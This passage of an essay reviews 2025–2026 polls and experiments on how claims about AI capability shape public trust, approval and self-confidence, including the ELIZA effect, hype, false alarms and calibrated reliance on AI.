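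Some older mathematicians think their colleagues are judging themselves by the wrong standard. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, argue that the main challenge is to preserve people's ability to understand and communicate mathematics, not to compete with machines at producing theorems. They want departments to consider talks, discussions and mentoring when hiring, instead of treating papers as decisive. Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, goes further and defines mathematics as a human practice. He writes that if society supported whoever or whatever produced the most mathematical truth, it would have to divide its resources among people, computer models and planks of wood purely by output.

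Some of the young mathematicians surveyed objected that explaining AI's proofs is an attractive future mainly for professors who already have permanent jobs, that nobody has offered to pay thousands of younger people to do it, and that AI may soon do that work too. A person's worth doesn't depend on proving theorems, and hearing this may be comforting, but it helps less while hiring committees still count candidates' theorems.

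### Results that may not last

Many of the reassuring experiments depend on participants having a low opinion of AI. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin note that their participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT became widely known. Reich and Teeny collected their data between June 2024 and February 2025. People who doubted then that a computer could write a decent story had some reason to, but they may think differently after using the models of 2026.

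In another experiment, Reich and Teeny showed 802 people either a good or a bad cartoon caption and again varied the supposed author. Believing that AI had written the caption raised people's confidence by 0.42 points. Seeing the good caption instead of the bad one lowered it by 1.40 points, more than three times as much. So a good caption by AI should leave people less confident than a bad one by a person, at roughly 2.9 compared with 3.9. If AI's creative work improves enough, seeing it could lower people's confidence even when they know AI made it.

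Two further studies, with 800 people each, tested what happens when AI's reputation improves. They described the creator of a piece of work as having more or less emotional depth, or more or less authenticity. People were less confident in their own abilities after reading the more flattering description, and this was as true for AI as for a human creator. Overall, people still saw AI as a weaker rival than a person. People who knew more about AI did not react differently to its poem, which suggests that its poor reputation for creativity was fairly stable at the time, though it could change.

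Santoro and Monin's result might hold for longer, because people can keep choosing new attributes to call distinctively human. Their 2023 list of such attributes included a sense of humour and a personality, but someone who regularly talks to a witty chatbot may no longer think either belongs there. People would find it harder to remove love and relationships from the list, although Kim and McGill's results suggest that a machine that seemed capable of them would do the most harm to how people see one another.

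None of these experiments isolated the word "superhuman", which is what Vallor objects to. A psychologist could show participants the same program reading the same X-rays, then tell half of them that it has "superhuman ability" and the other half that it "finds more fractures than the best radiologists". If the first group thought less of themselves, or of people in general, than the second group did, Vallor would be right about the word. If both groups felt equally diminished, the cause would be the program's performance, and more careful language would do little to help radiologists.

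## How capability claims shape public belief and trust

Telling people that a program is superhuman may change what they think of both the program and themselves. Pollsters often ask whether the public "trusts AI", but the phrase covers separate opinions about how capable AI is, whether to trust its answers or the company that runs it, and whether to approve of the technology. A woman with a rash might believe that a chatbot is good at recognising skin diseases, yet doubt the answer it gives her, refuse to let the company keep her photographs, and wish that nobody had invented it.

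### More capable and less welcome

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a telephone poll of 1,397 American adults from 19 to 23 March. In the poll, 76% said they could trust information from AI only some of the time (49%) or hardly ever (27%), while 21% said they could trust it most or almost all of the time. These figures had barely changed since April 2025. Over the same 11 months, the share who used AI to research topics they were curious about rose from 37% to 51%, and the share who expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%.

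The 76% figure depends heavily on the answer choices Quinnipiac offered. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) describes a November 2025 poll of 1,090 adults, in which 5% had "a lot of trust" in information from AI and 45% had "some". Someone who trusts a chatbot about recipes but not about tax law could choose "some" in both polls. NORC would count that person among the half of Americans who trust AI, while Quinnipiac would count them among the 76% who mostly don't.

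Talk of superhuman machines has evidently not persuaded most Americans that AI does ordinary tasks better than people. Bentley University and the polling company Gallup surveyed 3,270 adults from 4 to 11 May 2026 and asked them to compare AI with people task by task. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the public still thought AI did worse than people on every task that appeared in both the 2023 and 2026 surveys. But the share who thought so fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice, mostly because more people now thought AI did about as well as a person. Opinion on hiring recommendations hardly changed. The share who thought AI did better than people rose only for helping with homework, from 26% to 29%. Customising what people see online was one of AI's better results in 2023, but only 38% thought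 AI did it better than people (Tech Brew, 2023).

The table sets some of these results side by side.

| Opinion | Measure | Change | Pollster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI drives worse than people do | Down seven points since 2023 | Gallup |
| Trust in answers | AI's information is right to trust most or almost all of the time | Almost unchanged since April 2025, at 21% | Quinnipiac University |
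| Trust in companies | Businesses will use AI responsibly ("a lot" or "some" trust) | Down from 31% to 27% since 2025 | Gallup |
| Approval | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Up from 44% to 55% since April 2025 | Quinnipiac University |

Whether Americans appear to have turned against AI depends on the starting year. In Gallup's surveys, the share who said AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The public now thinks AI is more capable than it did in 2023 but disapproves of it about as much.

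*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults conducted from 17 to 23 February, found a similar split between personal benefit and wider disapproval. 30% of adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5% said chatbots hurt it. But 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and about six in ten had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly.

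Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. In the same Pew survey, 63% said it was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). When the polling centre AP-NORC asked 2,140 adults a similar question from 24 to 28 September, the results were 64% and 8% (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly" (76% to 54%). People who gave this answer disapprove of the pace of AI's progress but probably don't doubt that the progress is real, since someone who thought it was an illusion would have little reason to want it slowed.

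No single poll gives a reliable measure of how negative Americans are about AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of randomly sampled adults. Quinnipiac's question about harm had no middle option, and 55% answered negatively and 34% positively. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did, while 39% were negative and 9% were positive. In a second Pew survey, from June, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. The ratio of negative to positive answers ranges from 1.6 to nearly six, but negative answers outnumber positive ones in all five surveys.

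Roser also cites a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73% of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. They probably do, but the question didn't measure how likely they thought it was. People can be very concerned about something they know is unlikely, as a parent can be about kidnapping.

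Quinnipiac's March poll separated capability from trust most cleanly, by asking people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would rely on the AI alone, 14% would rely on a human alone and 81% wanted both. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 27% of Americans use AI every day, but fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision on a loan, a job application or parole without human supervision. So proof that AI is better than humans at a task wouldn't by itself persuade most people to hand the task over.

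### A more hopeful world

People in most other countries are more positive about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, carried out in March and April 2025. Across those countries, 59% thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% a year earlier, although 52% said they made them nervous. In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more than 80% expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and more people felt excited than nervous.

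Gallup found much the same in September 2026, with more adults feeling positive than negative about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). This optimism doesn't extend to employment, according to the main finding of Pew's own 37-country report, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026).

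The same few companies make the same claims about AI everywhere, so exposure to those claims can't fully explain why Americans are gloomier about AI than Singaporeans. Confidence in government may be part of the reason. In the Ipsos survey, 81% of people in Singapore trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31% in the United States, the lowest of any country surveyed. People who expect the state to step in when a product does harm may worry less about a powerful product.

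### Why AI can seem magical

Seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) suggest that people who know less about AI are more receptive to using it. Companies generally assume the opposite. All 36 senior executives surveyed for the paper at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

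In six of these studies, participants took a multiple-choice test of 17 or 25 questions about how AI works and where companies use it. The researchers compared their scores with their willingness to use AI. For five of the six studies, the table shows how willingness changed with each extra correct answer.

| Participants | Measure of willingness | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 234 students | Using a chatbot for four writing assignments (1 to 5) | −0.05 |
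| 401 online workers | How often they had used AI in the past six months (1 to 5) | −0.09 |
| 1,006 American adults | Preferring AI to a person for five tasks (1 to 7) | −0.10 |
| 1,000 online participants | General readiness to adopt AI products (1 to 7) | −0.04 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preferring AI to a person for 26 tasks (1 to 7) | −0.05 |

Among the 1,006 American adults recruited to match the national population, people with ten more correct answers scored about one point lower, on average, on the seven-point scale. In the remaining study that used a test, with another 1,006 people, the result depended on the task. Lower scorers were keener on AI for tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, such as a sense of humour, while higher scorers were keener on it for tasks that need only logic or calculation.

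Tully and colleagues attribute the result to a feeling of magic. Someone who doesn't know how a program predicts which jokes people will laugh at may be awestruck and feel that it has a sense of humour. They would be less amazed if they knew that it had found patterns in thousands of rated jokes. Lower scorers agreed more than higher scorers with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". But in the study of 1,000 people, they also rated AI as less capable and were more afraid of what it would do to humanity. So their enthusiasm for AI did not come from accepting large claims about its ability.

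The researchers measured people's knowledge but didn't try to change it, so the studies can't show whether a course on AI would make anyone less eager to use it. Among the 1,006 American adults, seeing AI as magical also accounted for only between a tenth and a third of the link between low scores and willingness to use it. Actual use sometimes shows the opposite pattern. NORC found that 78% of Americans with a university degree used AI in their personal lives, compared with 50% of those who had not gone beyond high school. A degree isn't the same as knowledge of AI, and graduates may have more occasions to use it, but a company that relied only on Tully and colleagues' studies might misjudge who its customers are.

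Tully and colleagues suggest that businesses could aim AI products at people who know less about AI, stress how magical the products seem, and bear in mind that demystifying AI "may inadvertently reduce its appeal". This might well work for a program that writes love poems. It would be poor advice for accounting software, because the preference for AI among people who know less about it reverses for logical tasks. An advertisement can also inspire awe without making false claims, for example by showing unedited footage of a chatbot writing a poem. Such an advertisement works best on the customers who are least likely to notice the product's mistakes, even though it isn't capability hype.

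### The ELIZA effect

People saw minds in computer programs long before ChatGPT. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched each message for keywords, swapped words such as "my" and "your", and fitted the result into a ready-made reply. A person who mentioned her mother might be asked to say more about her family, though the program contained no information about what a mother is. When ELIZA found no keyword, it used a vague phrase, such as a request to go on.

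In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on his program ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room after exchanging a few messages with it. The tendency to read understanding into a program's words is now called the ELIZA effect.

The ELIZA effect is harder to spot with the models of 2026, because they can do much of what they seem able to do. ELIZA couldn't help anyone with a contract, but a current model can, whether or not it understands contracts as a lawyer does. The risk today is more often that people infer one ability from another. If a chatbot consoles a patient tactfully, it may also seem reliable about medicine doses, although tact is no evidence that its advice on doses is accurate.

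### Changing the description but not the program

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) tested whether descriptions strengthen this effect by giving people different descriptions of the same program. All 310 participants talked to a mental-health chatbot, but some were told that it had caring motives, some that it was manipulative and others that it had no motives. People who saw it as caring also found it more trustworthy and thought it worked better. The descriptions mattered more when the chatbot ran on the language model GPT-3 than when it was a version of ELIZA.

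Written descriptions alone seem to have less effect. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, some in humanlike terms and some in technical ones. Overall, the humanlike wording made people no more likely to trust a product, and the kind of product affected trust more. This counts against the stronger claims that critics such as LaCroix and colleagues make about language, though reading about a product for a few minutes is very different from seeing years of advertising.

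The way a program delivers its answers has had clearer effects. In an experiment with 2,165 Americans, reported in *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Cohn and colleagues found that participants thought a system's information was more accurate when they heard a voice as well as reading the text. The system's use of "I" had a much less consistent effect. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how often models' answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate.

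In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto et al., 2025), 410 people rated a model's mental qualities, then answered questions and could revise their answers after seeing the model's advice. People who thought the model was more intelligent followed its advice more. People who credited it with more capacity for feelings and experience followed it less, if anything. These findings are correlational, but they suggest that calling a model "superintelligent" is more likely to increase reliance on its answers than calling it caring or conscious is.

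### Whether hype turned people against AI

Trust in AI's answers did not fall between the spring of 2025 and the spring of 2026, but approval of AI did. Hype could have contributed to that fall. People may have believed large claims about AI and been disappointed when they tried it, or they may have found the claims alarming because they believed them.

The polls are more consistent with public alarm than with disappointment. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and only 8% said slower. People who felt cheated by empty promises would be unlikely to answer that way. In forecasts reported by Stanford HAI, the public expected slower progress than AI experts did in 71% of the cases where the two groups differed about capability. One exception was whether AI would solve a famous mathematics problem by 2030, which the public thought more likely than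 the experts did. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof settled that question in September 2026.

The timing of changes in public concern gives little evidence about what caused them. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share of people more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52%. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and in 2023 people encountered a popular product, extravagant promises and prominent warnings of extinction, so the rise could be a response to any of them.

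Fear for jobs is a serious rival explanation, because it rose along with disapproval. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in 11 months. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points from a year before. In Gallup's survey with Bentley University, the share of adults under 30 who believed AI would cut jobs rose 13 points, and the share who believed it does more harm than good rose 11 points, the largest rise in that belief of any age group. But fear for jobs isn't fully separate from hype, because a graduate who has never seen AI replace anyone may have learned to expect it from executives' forecasts.

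NORC found that 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had at least some trust in its information, compared with 20% of people who never used it. This suggests, though not decisively, that distrust doesn't come from personal experience of AI's mistakes. People who caught AI in a serious error may have stopped using it and now count as non-users. Pew found that Americans who don't use chatbots most often cited a lack of interest as a major reason, ahead of worries about privacy and accuracy.

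Data centres have given people a more concrete grievance. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of Americans opposed having an AI data centre built in their community, and 72% of those opponents cited electricity costs (from a list that offered only costs, water use and noise). In a Politico poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, support for a new local data centre was 37%, but it fell to 23% if the centre added $5 to monthly energy bills and to 12% if it added $50. Worry about electricity bills can make people dislike AI without changing their view of what it can do. It is less likely to explain the jump in concern about AI by 2023, when few Americans had a new AI data centre to object to.

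Americans' distrust extends beyond AI companies. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) found that 80% believed businesses had raised prices more than necessary to increase their profits, and that 74% did not trust the federal government to act in society's interest. People who already hold such views may react badly to any powerful new product. But general distrust explains the low level of trust in AI companies better than it explains the change in a single year, because trust in businesses' use of AI had been rising until 2025.

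Most of these polls can't show which explanation is right, because several opinions changed together. Politico came closer with its question about bills, since it changed one fact and asked again. A proper test would randomly assign people to read an exaggerated claim by a company, a report of layoffs, an account of a chatbot's error or news of a rise in electricity prices. It would then measure belief in capability, trust in answers, trust in companies and approval separately. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments show that even brief reading can change some of these opinions, since headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. A longer study could follow the same people for several years to see whose approval fell after a layoff and whose fell after a data centre opened nearby.

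### False alarms and broken promises

Some of the best evidence on repeated warnings comes from tornadoes. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate, a typical difference, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths, presumably because fewer people took shelter.

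In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) studied the same problem in the laboratory. Participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, using advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. When the advice also gave the probability of freezing temperatures, people followed it more often and made better decisions.

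Most warnings about AI, unlike tornado warnings, can't yet be counted as false alarms. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade can't be checked until the 2030s, and even then survival wouldn't disprove it, because his own figures make survival the more likely outcome. Dario Amodei's warning that rogue agents might seize control of the internet within six months can be checked in March 2027. If nothing like that has happened by then, people may discount his next warning, even though he said only that it might happen. LeClerc and Joslyn's result suggests that he would lose less credibility if he gave a probability.

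So far the public shows little sign of tiring of these warnings. Jacob Coxon's resignation posts in September 2026 reached a far larger audience than similar posts had in 2024 and early 2026, and in a Quinnipiac poll that month, most Americans said they were concerned about human survival. However, the posts' reach doesn't show that people believed them, and people who had stopped listening years ago would not have shared them.

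In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe et al., 2020), 260 people worked with a chatbot that a person was secretly controlling, so it performed at a human level throughout. The researchers introduced it with different comparisons, such as a toddler or an experienced professional. People who expected less competence rated the chatbot more highly afterwards and were more willing to use it again. But when the researchers asked other people which system they would like to try, they preferred those that sounded more competent. These results suggest that companies can attract users by describing a system as highly competent, but may then lose them because it falls short of their expectations.

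Confident mistakes especially damage trust. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala and colleagues had people bet on whether an AI system's answers were right. A few confident wrong answers reduced people's trust and winnings, and both recovered very slowly. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people lose confidence in a computer's forecasts faster than in a person's after seeing both make the same mistake.

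In these experiments, people became wary of a system they had used. It is less clear whether they would also become wary of the next system, or of what a different company says about it. Sometimes that would be a mistake. A reader who stopped believing OpenAI's mathematical announcements after its false claim about the Erdős problems in October 2025 would have dismissed the Navier–Stokes proof 11 months later.

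### Trust that follows the task

People can trust AI too much or too little. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), the engineers John Lee and Katrina See described the goal as calibration, a match between how much people trust a machine and what it can do. Since AI is much better at some tasks than others, a well-informed person would trust it more on the tasks it does well.

People can get better results by relying on an AI system only for tasks it does better than they do. In a hypothetical example, an AI system correctly answers 95 of 100 questions about contracts but only 55 of 100 questions that involve counting objects in photographs. A person working alone gets 75 right on each set. She scores 150 out of 200 whether she accepts all of the AI's answers or ignores them all, but 170 if she uses the AI for the contracts and does the counting herself.

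When pollsters ask how much of the time people can trust AI, the answer has to cover all kinds of tasks, so "only some of the time" may be sensible. Questions about single tasks are more informative. Semafor's *Americans turning to AI for financial advice but confidence low, poll shows* (2026) reports that fewer than a third of Americans had at least some confidence in financial advice from AI, compared with 79% for human advisers. Judging whether that gap is too large would require comparing the advice itself.

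The popular preference for having both a doctor and an AI read every scan isn't always justified. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to lower performance, probably because people overruled it when it was right.

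Wording that conveys uncertainty has helped people judge when to rely on AI. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions along with an AI system's answers. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. An impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear" had a weaker effect. Steyvers and colleagues found that people were better at judging answers when the wording matched the model's actual confidence. Such wording helps only if the model's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

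In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways of slowing people down, such as making them decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion. They report that this reduced people's acceptance of wrong suggestions more than explaining the AI's reasoning did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most, so a company competing for customers has little reason to adopt them.

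Teaching people how AI works might also help, even if it makes AI seem less magical. In the last of Tully and colleagues' studies, people who knew more about AI were keener to use it for logic and calculation and less keen to use it for tasks that seem to need human feeling. These preferences would be roughly right if AI were better at the logical tasks, but the researchers did not test whether it was. If a program with no sense of humour could still do a good job of reading a cartoon aloud to a blind child, being less keen to use it for that task would be a mistake.
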